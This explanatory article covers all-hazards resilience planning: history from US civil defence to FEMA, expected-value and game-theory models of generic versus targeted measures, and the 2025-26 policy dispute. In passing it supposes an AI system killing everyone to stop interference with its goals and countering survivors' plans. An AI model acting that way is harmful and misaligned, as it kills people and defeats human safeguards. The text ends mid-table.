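# Cause-independent resilience to catastrophes from advanced technology

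## What cause-independent resilience is and where the idea came from

Cause-independent resilience is the idea that some preparations reduce the harm of a catastrophe whatever starts it, so a government or company can justify paying for them before it knows what will go wrong. For example, a hospital's backup generator keeps the ventilators running whether a storm, a cyberattack or a software fault cut off power from the grid.

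The blackout across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was close to a pure case of cause-independent resilience. Hospitals in Madrid and Catalonia put routine work on hold and treated critical patients on generator power, Power Technology reported, before anyone knew the cause. The Spanish prime minister said that afternoon that he ruled out no hypothesis, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout in Spain*, and the grid operator's preliminary view a day later excluded a cyberattack, the weather and human error. The Spanish grid was running normally by 11 a.m. on 29 April, with the cause still unknown, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The energy minister gave the government's account in June. Euronews (2025) reported that, according to this account, small failures in the south had set off larger ones and poor planning by grid operators was partly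 to blame. That finding matters for preventing another blackout, but the generators had protected patients without it.

The same reasoning applies much less obviously to a catastrophe that begins with an AI system, an engineered pathogen or a deliberate attack on infrastructure. The Iberian blackout lasted hours and left the hospitals' own equipment intact. A larger event might last longer and damage that equipment, and some events would involve an intelligent agent with reasons to want the backup to fail too.

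### Generic measures, targeted measures and coverage

A hazard is anything that can start a catastrophe, whether an accident, an attack, a natural event or the behaviour of an AI system. A targeted measure works against one named hazard, as a vaccine does against one virus. Planners choose a generic measure without knowing which hazard will occur, because they expect it to reduce the harm from many.

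Whether a defence is cause-independent is a matter of degree. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), by the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, describes a spectrum from narrow to broad. Research on deflecting asteroids is at the narrow end. Restricting access to dangerous information is in the middle, because it hampers many kinds of malicious groups, whatever system they mean to attack. Efforts to improve the conditions on which most defences depend are at the broad end. One such condition is international cooperation, which even a regional war can damage.

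Good generic measures differ from poor ones in their coverage, meaning which hazards they work against and how much of the loss they remove for each. A hospital's backup generator helps in nearly any event that cuts grid power. It works poorly in a flood if it is in the basement, and it adds almost nothing in a pandemic, when the hospital has power but lacks staff and beds. Cause-independent measures therefore still rest on assumptions. A hospital that buys a generator assumes that its next emergency will involve a loss of power, but assumes little about what will cause that loss.

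Four capacities come up again and again in proposals of this kind:

- Redundancy means having more units than the job needs, so that some can fail without loss of the function. A hospital that can run on one generator installs two.
- Detection means noticing harm early. Clinics can report an unusual cluster of pneumonia before anyone has identified the microbe.
- Backup supply means stored or substitute sources of food, power, medicine, data or communication, such as a grain reserve that feeds a region through a failed harvest.
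- Recovery planning means settling in advance who restores what, and in which order. An electricity company's written sequence for restarting a dead grid is one example.

Redundant units that are supposedly separate can all fail from one shared cause, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, two identical generators that draw on the same tank will both stop if the fuel is bad. The usual remedy is diversity, which means using units that do the same job in different ways, such as a diesel generator and a bank of batteries.

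### Three layers of defence

Generic measures can act at different points in a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors distinguish three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from growing into a global catastrophe, which does severe damage to human life or civilisation worldwide. Resilience, which they define strictly, is whatever keeps a global catastrophe from ending in human extinction. For example, people who live far from everyone else or have several years of stored food might survive and rebuild. Most proposals for food reserves or recovery plans have the less extreme goal of helping as many people as possible survive and restoring what they depend on.

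Knowing the cause matters most for prevention. Deflecting an asteroid has nothing in common with keeping a virus inside a laboratory. For response, what counts is how the damage spreads, and here Cotton-Barratt and colleagues can already give advice that fits many hazards: detect damage early, shorten the delay between detection and action, and make sure that the event cannot disable the plan for dealing with it. (Their example is a plan for power cuts that exists only on computers.)

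By the time the last layer of defence is needed, quite different causes may have left the world in a similar state. An asteroid strike or a nuclear war that began with a false alarm could darken the sky and stop crops from growing, and the same food stores would help after either. A lethal engineered pandemic would spread through people, so isolated, self-sufficient communities would offer more protection than food stores. Both measures might fail against an AI system that set out to kill everyone to prevent interference with its goals, because it could anticipate the survivors' plans and counter them. The hazards therefore still fall into a handful of types, and no single store or shelter protects against all of them.

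The layers also have a simple arithmetic. For a given hazard, let *c* be the probability that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Let *g* be the probability that this catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. The overall probability of extinction from that hazard is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

As an invented example, suppose *c* is 0.1, *g* is 0.5 and *e* is 0.02. Then *p* is 0.001, and halving any one of the three factors lowers it to 0.0005. Reducing *c* by 0.05 is enough to halve *p*, but reducing *g* by 0.05 only lowers *p* to 0.0009. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that one should ask which factor a given amount of money can halve the most times. Because each extra dollar spent on a layer achieves less than the last, they expect a large budget to do best when it is spread over all three. An exception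 is a large asteroid strike, after which a global catastrophe is close to certain, so money for the response layer would do more good in the other two.

With several hazards, there is one such product for each. A generic measure lowers a factor in many of the products at once, and its coverage specifies which products those are and how much it lowers the factor in each. The formula leaves out how hazards and layers affect one another, as the authors acknowledge, and their example shows why this matters. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two aircraft collided on a runway at an airport congested with flights diverted by a terrorist attack elsewhere. The congestion had forced the airport to stop keeping taxiing and departing planes on separate routes, so the attack had removed the protection against the collision.

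"Resilience" also has a wider sense, which is easily confused with the narrower one. In *Resilience Strategies and Approaches to Contain Systemic Threats*, a paper for the OECD, Linkov, Trump and Hynes (2019) use the word for a system's ability to prepare for, absorb, recover from and adapt to adverse events. They call the approach "threat agnostic" because it assumes that some disruption will come without trying to predict which. Resilience in this sense includes much of the response layer, so "resilience layer" is the safer term for survival and recovery alone. Linkov and his co-authors also warn that a strategy that strengthens a system against some stresses now may make it more vulnerable to other shocks later.

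### From civil defence to all hazards

Much of the practice grew out of American preparations for nuclear war. Before that, the federal government had provided disaster aid case by case. The National Academy of Public Administration (1993), in *Coping With Catastrophe*, counted more than 100 instances of such aid between 1803, when Congress helped Portsmouth, New Hampshire, after a fire, and 1950. In 1950 Congress passed permanent legislation on disaster aid and also authorised federal planning for civil defence, with matching grants to help states and cities buy supplies and equipment.

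For most of the next two decades, emergency planning at every level of government focused on the prospect of nuclear attack, although civil defence organisations also trained volunteers and taught people about fire and flood safety. No attack came, but after the Alaskan earthquake of 1964 and a run of destructive hurricanes, Congress passed laws that divided responsibility among still more programmes. By the late 1970s there were calls for "dual use", meaning that equipment and staff intended for war should also serve in floods and storms.

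State governors, who had to deal with all these federal offices at once, pressed hardest for change. The National Governors' Association took up the subject in 1977 and, in its report a year later, asked for a single federal agency with counterparts in the states. It also asked for "comprehensive emergency management", a concept built on four functions (mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery) that apply to any kind of disaster. The Pentagon's civil defence agency then published the association's guide to the concept, *Comprehensive emergency management* (1979).

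President Carter's 1978 reorganisation plan created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) by merging that civil defence agency with the federal offices for disaster relief, flood insurance and fire prevention. Dual use was one of the plan's stated aims. The planners' thinking was more modest than the later slogan of "all hazards" might suggest. One person from FEMA's early days recalled that planners assumed its programmes were related "not at their cores, but at their margins", and that this would be enough to make the merger worthwhile. A good part of the case for generic preparation still depends on how much preparations for different hazards overlap.

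The merger went badly at first. Each programme arrived with its political appointees still in place, and another participant compared it to baking a cake with "the milk still in the bottle". After the slow federal response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the Academy's panel recommended that every part of FEMA work towards an all-hazards objective and that the parts differ only in function.

In practice, the focus of all-hazards planning has tended to follow the most recent disaster. CNA (2026), an American research organisation, describes shifts towards terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, regional planning for large natural disasters after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005, and public health during the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009. *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War*, a hostile account of the agency's history, puts the decisive narrowing earlier, under James Lee Witt,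 whom President Clinton appointed director in 1993. Witt's 18-page plan for renewing the agency did not mention civil defence. It folded those programmes into an all-hazards mission that, on this account, had come to mean natural disasters. Boyd and Wilson (2025) see a similar gap in New Zealand, where a draft government briefing on long-term resilience deals with familiar local natural hazards and omits nuclear war, very large volcanic eruptions and bioengineered pandemics.

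### Adoption for global catastrophes

People who study global catastrophes took up the idea later. In 2018 Baum and Barrett, the founders of the think tank Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, proposed an "integrated assessment" that would study nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and other such risks together. RAND (2024) has since assessed global catastrophic risks for the US Department of Homeland Security.

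Sepasspour's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023) moves from assessing the hazards together to making policy for them together. The institute describes it as the first report to apply the all-hazards framework to policy on global catastrophes. Sepasspour, a former Australian government policy official, proposes two kinds of policy. "Overarching" policy treats global catastrophic risk as a single subject. A government would assess the whole set of risks, run common monitoring and warning protocols, and plan for response and recovery across the set. "Cross-cutting" policy works through existing fields such as health, infrastructure or foreign affairs. For example, a change in health policy can alter several catastrophic risks, and those risks should in turn shape health policy. Sepasspour asks researchers to study the conditions that make many catastrophes more likely or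 worse, and funders to pay for that work specifically. She also asks advocates to draft policy options, and governments to develop policy with experts.

The argument is largely by analogy. Different disasters often need similar responses, so governments do better to prepare for them together, and the same should be true of global catastrophes. Sepasspour is not neutral, having co-founded Global Shield, an organisation that promotes all-hazards policy, but that is no reason to reject the analogy. A more serious problem is that emergency management relies on outside help. When a disaster overwhelms a town, the county steps in, then the state, then the federal government, and each brings help from places the disaster has spared. A global catastrophe may leave few such places. The planning methods could still work reasonably well, but the supplies would have to be in place beforehand.

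### What an all-hazards plan contains

In all-hazards planning, planners start with the functions that most emergencies need, such as warning and communications, and then add supplements for particular hazards. On paper, the approach has never treated every hazard as equally likely or equally serious, or excluded measures against particular ones. The name can suggest otherwise, and so could the definition in the National Academies' *Acronyms and Glossary*, which contrasts "all-hazards" with "agent-specific". The US federal government began to turn away from the approach in 2025.

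FEMA's *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996) calls the planning process "risk-based" and follows its chapters on the general plan with one on the unique aspects of certain hazards. A FEMA report to the Senate on emergency management capability similarly covers thirteen common functions first, then separately analyzes hurricanes, earthquakes, radiological emergencies and chemical weapons stockpiles, among others. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires each American hospital to base its emergency plan on an all-hazards assessment of its own risks and to include strategies for the events identified. For example, a hospital on a flood plain would buy the same generator as any other hospital but install it on an upper floor.

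### Three conditions that may defeat the idea

This reasoning assumes that the backup still works when the main system has failed, that there is time to use it, and that nobody is trying to get around it. The first assumption fails when failures are correlated, meaning that a single event disables both the main system and its backup. A cyberattack would do this if it reached the hospital's generator controls as well as the grid. The second fails when the damage is complete before anyone can detect the event and act. The third fails when the hazard is adversarial, meaning that it is directed by an agent that observes defences and adapts to them. Such an agent may be able to study the preparations and choose an attack that they do not cover.

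## The expected-value argument and what it still has to assume

Generic measures compete for money with targeted ones, which usually do more against the single hazard they were designed for. The standard way to compare the two is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. This calculation requires some information about causes, though much less than one might think.

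### The formula and the threshold

For each cause of catastrophe, take the probability that it strikes in a given year, the loss it would inflict, and the share of that loss that the measure would remove. A generic measure is then worth

the sum, over all causes, of probability × share of loss removed × loss.

A targeted measure is worth one term of that sum, the term for its own cause.

Suppose for simplicity that every cause would inflict the same loss *L*, and that the generic measure removes the same share *a* of it each time. If the total probability of catastrophe is *P*, the generic measure is worth *a* × *P* × *L* a year. Now let *s* be one cause's share of the total risk, and let *b* be the share of the loss that a measure targeted at that cause removes. The targeted measure is worth *b* × *s* × *P* × *L*. Both expressions contain *P* and *L*, which cancel, so at equal cost the targeted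 measure is the better buy when

*s* > *a* / *b*.

A targeted measure against one cause is worth choosing over a generic measure when that cause's share of the total risk exceeds the generic measure's effectiveness divided by the targeted measure's. If some causes would do more damage than others, the same test works with shares of the expected loss instead of shares of the probability. If the targeted measure costs half as much as the generic one, the required share is also halved.

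### A worked illustration

The numbers here are invented. A catastrophe that would cost $100 billion has a total probability of 1% a year, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The generic measure removes 20% of any loss it covers and the targeted measure removes 60%, so the threshold is one third. The targeted measure always addresses the largest cause, or any one of the causes if they are equal.

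| How the risk is distributed | Generic measure saves per year | Targeted measure saves per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal causes | $200 million | $120 million |
| One cause has half the risk | $200 million | $300 million |
| One cause has four fifths of the risk, and the generic measure does nothing against it | $40 million | $480 million |

If five causes share the risk equally, each accounts for 20%, which is below the threshold. The generic measure would still be the better choice if the shares were 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%. The planner would not need to know which cause had which share, only be confident that none had more than a third. To that extent, the claim that one can justify a preparation without knowing what will go wrong is sound.

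Not knowing which cause carries the most risk also favors the generic measure, because a targeted measure has to be aimed at the right cause to be worthwhile. Suppose the planner knows that one of the five causes accounts for half the risk, but not which one. A target picked at random accounts for 20% of the risk on average, so the targeted measure's expected saving drops from $300 million to $120 million, and the generic measure is again the better choice.

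When the generic measure misses the largest cause, it reduces only the remaining risk, so the threshold for preferring the targeted measure falls. The targeted measure is now better once 0.6 × *s* exceeds 0.2 × (1 − *s*), which happens when the share *s* exceeds one quarter. The generic measure may also no longer be worth its price. At $50 million a year, it is well worth buying in the first two cases but not in the third.

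The total risk does not affect which of the two measures is the better buy, but it does affect whether either is worth buying. At a total risk of 0.2% a year instead of 1%, the generic measure would save only $40 million even with full coverage, less than the $50 million it costs. The planner therefore does not need to estimate the probability of each cause, but still has to judge how large the total risk is, how much of it comes from a single cause, and what the measure covers.

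### Ord's estimates as a test

The best-known attempt to estimate these numbers for the worst catastrophes comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. His book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any collapse or dystopia from which humanity could never recover. Ord put the risk from "unaligned" AI, broadly meaning AI systems whose goals conflict with human values, at 1 in 10, the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. MichaelA (2020) notes with some surprise in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that Ord also gave 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks, and 1 in 50 for a group of others that includes nanotechnology and dystopian scenarios.

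On these figures AI accounts for 60% of the total risk, far above the threshold of one third. (The separate entries add up to about 0.19 rather than one sixth, but AI's share of that sum is still 53%.) If the effectiveness figures from the illustration applied, a generic measure that covered everything would lower the century's risk by 3.3 percentage points, and a measure targeted at AI would lower it by 6. A generic measure that did nothing about AI, perhaps because an AI system was seeking out the survivors, would lower the risk by only 1.3 points, less than the 2 points from a measure targeted at engineered pandemics.

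The 60% effectiveness is the weak part of this calculation, because it is much easier to name AI as the largest risk than to find a measure that removes most of that risk. Given Ord's shares, a measure targeted at AI has to remove more than a third of AI risk to beat a generic measure that removes a fifth of total risk.

Targeted measures cannot address hazards that nobody has thought of, so the generic measure has no competitor for unforeseen risks. If it also removed a fifth of that risk, that reduction alone would lower the century's total risk by about 1 in 150. Whether it would remove that much is a guess, because its coverage can be checked only against known hazards.

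Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which is enough to reverse the result. If the true risk from AI were 1 in 30 and the other estimates stayed the same, AI's share would fall to 27% and the generic measure would come out ahead. At 3 in 10, AI's share would be 77%. MichaelA thinks even a factor of three is too confident for a subject like this, and suggests that some of the estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

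MichaelA also points out that Ord never exactly defined "unaligned AI". The entry might cover only systems that pursue their own goals, or it might also include systems that obey a malicious operator or upset the nuclear balance as a side effect of doing what they were built for. The definition matters to the test because if AI risk came from five unrelated mechanisms of equal size, and each needed its own remedy, no single remedy would address more than 12% of the total and the generic measure would win easily. A "cause" in the formula therefore has to mean whatever one targeted measure can cover, which may not match an entry on a list of risks.

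The top entry in any list of rough guesses is also likely to be too high, because random error probably helped put it there. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* (titotal, 2026) applies this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, to rankings like Ord's. titotal disclaims expertise in the subject, and the factor of 50,000 deserves little weight. The direction of the bias is more secure: a ranking makes risk look more concentrated than it is. Correcting for this would make both the generic and the targeted measure less valuable, but would favour the generic one.

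*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues for discarding such numbers altogether. If that is right, a planner cannot use a figure like 1 in 10 to justify a measure against AI. But the planner also cannot conclude that AI's share of the risk is small, so the coverage problem remains.

The size of the loss is as disputed as the probability. A model on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog undercuts the assumption that a high total existential risk automatically makes preparation more valuable. Suppose that every century of human life has value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of human extinction. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and the expected ones after it. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so the gain is *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, or *f* × *v*. The risk cancels out, and even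 eliminating it for a century is worth no more than one century of human life. If the value of successive centuries rises steadily instead, the gain becomes *f* × *v*/*r*, and someone who thinks the risk is 100 times higher should value the same fractional cut one-hundredth as much. Neither result changes the ranking of a generic and a targeted measure that last equally long, because both measures' values are rescaled by the same amount.

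Ord's figures are now mostly of historical interest. In the February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up, with a mixed picture for pandemics and AI. Ord gave no new numbers, explaining that the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of 10, and none had moved that far. Ord also acknowledged that the AI estimate dates from a time when the leading systems were game-playing programs.

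The same talk gives a good example of a measure that is generic within one class of hazards. Filters and germicidal ultraviolet light in offices and schools would remove many kinds of airborne pathogen, natural or engineered, including ones not yet identified. They would also reduce colds and flu every winter. In the formula, that adds a term with a small loss and a probability close to 1, which could offset much of the equipment's cost before any pandemic. The case for a measure with such everyday benefits depends much less on estimates of catastrophic risk.

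### When nobody can supply the probabilities

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky based a theory of safety on the difficulty of making such estimates. In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of his book *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means that a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them before they do damage. Resilience, in the wide sense of the word, is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared and to learn from them.

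Wildavsky's rule for choosing between anticipation and resilience depends on how well people can predict what is coming and how well they know what to do about it. He recommends anticipation when both are good and more reliance on resilience when either is poor, because a preventive measure based on a wrong forecast or a wrong remedy may do more harm than good and uses up money that would have improved safety elsewhere. Anticipation has strict conditions, since planners must know what will happen, when, how to stop it and how much to do, and must then do it. In the formula, a planner needs these conditions to name the cause and trust the targeted measure's effectiveness. Without them, the 60% in the illustration might be zero or negative.

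Resilience requires a stock of resources that people can use for almost any purpose. In an essay for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky list organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication, which is much broader than generators and grain reserves. The list also supports a political conclusion, since they believe that capitalism accumulates such resources fastest, through decentralised trial and error.

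Trial and error only works if people survive the errors. Wildavsky's theory includes a "rule of sacrifice", according to which the whole stays stable because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. The rest of society can learn from a bankrupt company or a failed drug, but after a global catastrophe there may be no unharmed part of society left to learn. *The Prophylactic Presidency*, an earlier article by Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), makes an exception for such cases. If the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, they write, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". This exception may be more relevant to the hazards in Ord's list than the rule of sacrifice is.

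In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist Short (1990) found the assumptions behind the preference for resilience "at least questionable, and at worst dangerous." Wildavsky measured total benefit and harm and paid little attention to who bore them, so he gave no special consideration to people hurt by other people's experiments. Short also credited some of the past century's gains in health to public monitoring that governments had set up in advance, which looks a lot like anticipation. Backup systems divide a risk only as long as they fail independently. Wildavsky stated this condition, and Short considered it critical because tightly connected systems often violate it.

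A more formal response to missing probabilities is to look for a robust choice, one that does tolerably well across all the possibilities the planner takes seriously. One version is to pick the measure with the best worst case. Another is to pick the measure whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what a measure saves and what the best available measure would have saved. Neither version uses probabilities for the possibilities themselves.

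In a variant of the earlier illustration, the expected loss is still $1 billion a year from five causes, but the planner cannot tell whether the risk is evenly spread, cause A accounts for 60% of it, or cause B does. In the last two cases, each of the other four causes accounts for 10%. The table gives the annual saving in millions of dollars.

| Measure | Risk evenly spread | A dominates | B dominates |
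|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, covers every cause | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Generic, does nothing against B | 160 | 180 | 80 |
| Targeted at A | 120 | 360 | 60 |
| Targeted at B | 120 | 60 | 360 |

If the planner can buy a generic measure with full coverage, that measure beats both targeted ones by a wide margin under either rule. Its worst case is 200, against 60 for either targeted measure, and its largest regret is 160, against 300. If the only generic measure available misses cause B, it still beats them, but narrowly, with a worst case of 80 against 60 and a largest regret of 280 against 300.

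Adding a fourth possibility, in which B has 90% of the risk, makes both rules favor targeting B. In that case, the generic measure that misses B would save $20 million, while the measure targeted at B would save $540 million. So a robust choice doesn't require probabilities, but it depends heavily on which possibilities the planner includes. People who disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is worth taking seriously will also disagree about the robust choice, for the same reason that they disagree about the expected values.

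Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, doubts that poor knowledge of a threat is a reason to favour resilience. Threats are rarely completely unknown, and the little that people do know is enough for both risk analysis and resilience planning. Baum considers both approaches useful for some poorly understood threats, and gives Venice during the Black Death as the example. For AI, however, Baum suggests that lowering the probability of the catastrophe may achieve more than building resilience to it. In the formula, this means that the generic measure removes only a small share of the loss from a cause that might dominate.

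### Dividing a budget between layers

Choosing between generic and targeted measures is separate from choosing where in a catastrophe to intervene. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' formula covers the second choice. In *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, prevention lowers *c*, response lowers *g* and resilience lowers *e*. A generic measure that lowers *e* by a fifth for every hazard removes a fifth of the total extinction risk, which is the "share of loss removed" in the expected-value formula.

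Some invented prices show when it makes sense to spread the money. Suppose the first halving of *c* costs $10 million and the price doubles for each further halving, and that *g* has the same prices. Halving *e*, the third layer, is harder and starts at $40 million. With $10 million, a government can afford only one halving of *c* or *g*, so it can't spread the money. With $60 million, it can halve both *c* and *g* twice, which divides the risk by 16. The next halving of any of the three then costs $40 million, so a government should spend on *e* only if its budget is larger than $60 million.

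The model therefore gives a single small donor reason to look for the layer that others have neglected, where the first and cheapest halvings may still be available, but no reason to fund all three layers.

The model cannot show how to divide money among hazards without specifying how each factor responds to spending, which the paper does not attempt. Cost-effectiveness models of backup food and power are attempts to estimate some of those responses. The formula also ignores interactions that can raise or lower risk. For example, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a treatment but also hinder terrorists. The paper leaves open whether it is better to work on single risks, groups of risks, or the background conditions that weaken every defence.

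The model counts only extinction, so halving *c* and halving *e* are equally good in it. But halving *c* also halves the expected deaths from catastrophes that stop short of extinction, while halving *e* alone leaves those deaths unchanged. A government that wants to avoid those deaths as well as extinction should therefore give more weight to prevention and response than the model suggests.

### The dispute over all-hazards planning

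Since 2025 the American government has favored targeted measures, at least in its language. The White House order of 18 March 2025, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, directed officials to revise infrastructure policy to "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach", and to move preparedness and response policy away from all-hazards planning too. It also called for a National Risk Register that would quantify natural and malicious risks to infrastructure and guide federal budgets and state and private investments.

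The order called for a national strategy within 90 days. President Trump issued the strategy more than a year late, on 23 June 2026, according to the White House's *Presidential Message on National Preparedness Month* (2026). The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) states the new position most bluntly, declaring that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility". The administration instead wants "targeted investments" with measurable returns.

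The arithmetic supports part of this. If one hazard makes up a large enough share of a region's risk, a dollar spent on that hazard does more than a dollar spent on general readiness, and a government needs some estimate of the shares to know whether this is the case. A city that loses far more to floods than to everything else combined should probably build flood defences first. A good risk register would identify such places.

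The White House's argument for the change is weaker. Right after its sentence about the limit of utility, the strategy says that disasters keep costing taxpayers more. Those costs could rise even if general preparations removed the same share of every loss as before, because losses can grow as storms worsen or people build in exposed places. Showing that all-hazards planning had stopped working would require comparing the losses with what they would have been without it. The strategy doesn't make that comparison or estimate any hazard's share of the risk. It says the register meant to provide those estimates has yet to be implemented.

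The strategy also instructs planners to base their numbers on "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This is a reasonable guard against wild guesses, but it biases the comparison towards familiar disasters. Hazards without precedent are the most likely to be left out of the sum, which in effect gives them a probability of zero. A register can list only risks that somebody has named, so even a complete one would omit a fifth of the total risk if Ord's figures are right.

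Defenders of the old approach reply that it already does what the order asks for. Marble, an emergency management specialist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, argues in *It's Not Broken, Just Misunderstood* that the critics have misread it. The 2025 conference abstract, which predates the strategy, points to the plans' annexes for particular hazards and to the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, a standard American procedure for ranking threats that should already be guiding investments.

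Marble is right about the design, which matches FEMA's 1996 planning guide. Marble writes that managers should "in theory" already be taking a risk-informed approach, but the abstract contains no data on whether they do. If many local plans consist of a general part and some neglected annexes, the administration has a fair complaint about practice, even though it describes the theory incorrectly.

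The two sides differ less in substance than in their slogans. The White House asks states to establish "reliable stockpiles", industry to eliminate single points of failure and be able to increase production in an emergency, and families to keep basic supplies. It also wants better early warning and secure communications. Nearly all of these measures are generic. In September 2026 the White House repeated that energy, communications, water, food and health systems must keep running through a crisis, without specifying the kind.

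The strategy may make a larger practical difference by changing who pays. It shifts responsibility to states and communities and keeps the federal government for events that no state can manage alone. The formula shows a drawback of this for generic supplies. Suppose each of 50 states has a 2% chance per year of needing a certain reserve of equipment. A reserve that belongs to one state will be useful about once in 50 years, while a shared one will be useful about once a year, as long as the states do not all need it together. Sharing therefore gets much more use out of the same equipment in ordinary disasters, but it loses this advantage in a nationwide catastrophe, when local reserves might be the only ones within reach.

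The European Union made the opposite choice in March 2025, the same month as the American order, when its Preparedness Union Strategy adopted the all-hazards approach by name. Both choices could be right. Generic measures should take a larger share of preparedness spending in Europe if its risks are more evenly spread than those of an American state on a hurricane coast, or if European governments are less sure which risk is largest.

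Britain has gone in a similar direction to the EU. *Cyber Attacks, Extreme Weather and Infrastructure Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that ministers want the country to prepare for several overlapping emergencies instead of one major crisis at a time, and are asking households to keep some essentials at home. Overlap is a problem for the expected-value formula, which adds up the causes as if all the preparations were available for each one. A household's torch works equally well in a storm, a cyberattack, or both at once, but mobile generators already sent to a flooded region cannot also go to a city that has lost its grid.

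## Game theory: when others react to the preparations

The expected-value formula assumes that preparations do not change the probability of each cause. This is true for a hurricane, but the probability of a given attack by an adversary, such as a terrorist group, a hostile state or possibly an AI system, depends partly on what the defender has done. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on others' choices, is the usual tool for such problems.

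### Average loss and worst case

Suppose a catastrophe can arrive by ten routes and does 100 units of damage whichever it takes. For the same money, a government can either cut the damage by 90% on nine routes and leave the tenth undefended, or cut it by 20% on all ten. The average damage matters for a natural hazard, which is equally likely to take any route whatever the defences, but an attacker who knows the defences will take the route that does the most damage.

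| Plan | Average damage from a random hazard | Damage from an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 100 |
| 90% cut on nine routes | 19 | 100 |
| 20% cut on all ten routes | 80 | 80 |

The plan with a gap is much better than the other plan against chance, but it is worthless against the attacker. Gaps in coverage therefore do more harm when there is an opponent, and a generic measure without gaps becomes relatively more valuable, even though it removes no more damage than before.

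Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar contrast in how to divide a limited budget among sites. A defender facing chance events should concentrate the money on the sites where it achieves most, while one facing a strategic opponent should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither matches the common practice of funding each site in proportion to its risk.

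Most governments face both kinds of hazard. If an informed attacker causes a fraction *q* of the catastrophes in the illustration, the plan with the gap has an expected damage of 19 + 81*q*. This is below 80 until *q* passes about 75%, so the existence of attackers does not by itself justify planning for the worst case.

*Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) uses the same kind of weighted sum, combining the worst case for a strategic attacker with an average for one who ignores the defences. Its results for 47 American urban areas were more favourable to game theory. Planning for a strategic attacker generally led to smaller losses, even when the attacker was much more likely to be non-strategic than strategic. One probable reason is that the defender in this model can divide the budget freely. In the main case, the non-strategic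 attacker also picks among the most valuable cities, so money spent there helps against both types.

Attackers sometimes change their methods in response to defences. Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009), in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, give the hypothetical example that if every American post office had publicly installed equipment to sterilise anthrax, the next attacker might have used a private courier. A chapter by Guikema in the same book reviews research suggesting that terrorists moved from hijackings to other attacks, such as assassinations, when governments made hijacking harder.

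An attacker may also know things that the defender does not. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, work through a case with two possible attacks, either of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%. The defender can protect against one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or against both, cutting the deaths from each to 200,000. B looks like the attacker's obvious choice. If the attacker chooses it, protecting against B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for protecting against both.

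Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and turns to A in the 40% of cases where B will not. Protecting against B alone still saves 540,000 lives, but protecting against both saves 576,000. This advantage is small and disappears if the attacker's research reveals little. But the defender may have no way of knowing how much the attacker can learn, so Brown and Cox recommend a choice that is robust across all the probabilities the attacker might act on.

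### When defence deters and when it provokes

Attackers can also change how hard they try. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, model a defender who faces both an attacker and natural disasters. The defender decides how much to spend protecting each target against attack and how much against disaster, while the attacker decides how much effort to put into each target. The attacker's effort makes a successful attack more likely and the defender's spending against attack makes it less likely, with diminishing returns to both.

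For a single target, the attacker's payoff is

(probability that the attack succeeds × value of the damage to the attacker) − cost of the effort.

The defender wants to minimise

(probability that the attack succeeds + probability of disaster damage) × loss + cost of protection.

Adding the two probabilities is accurate enough when both are small. Zhuang and Bier consider games in which each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, and games in which the defender moves first and the attacker sees the defender's choice.

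In one of their examples, the probability of a successful attack is

*a* / (10 × (*a* + *d* + *c*)),

where *a* is the attacker's effort, *d* is the spending on defence against attack and *c* is the security that the target already has. If *c* is 1 and each unit of effort costs the attacker 1, the attacker's best response depends on how much the damage is worth to them.

| Value of the damage to the attacker | Effort against an undefended target | Effect of more defence | Defence needed to deter completely |
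|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | None, because the attacker is not interested | 0 |
| 25 | 0.6 | Effort falls steadily | 1.5 |
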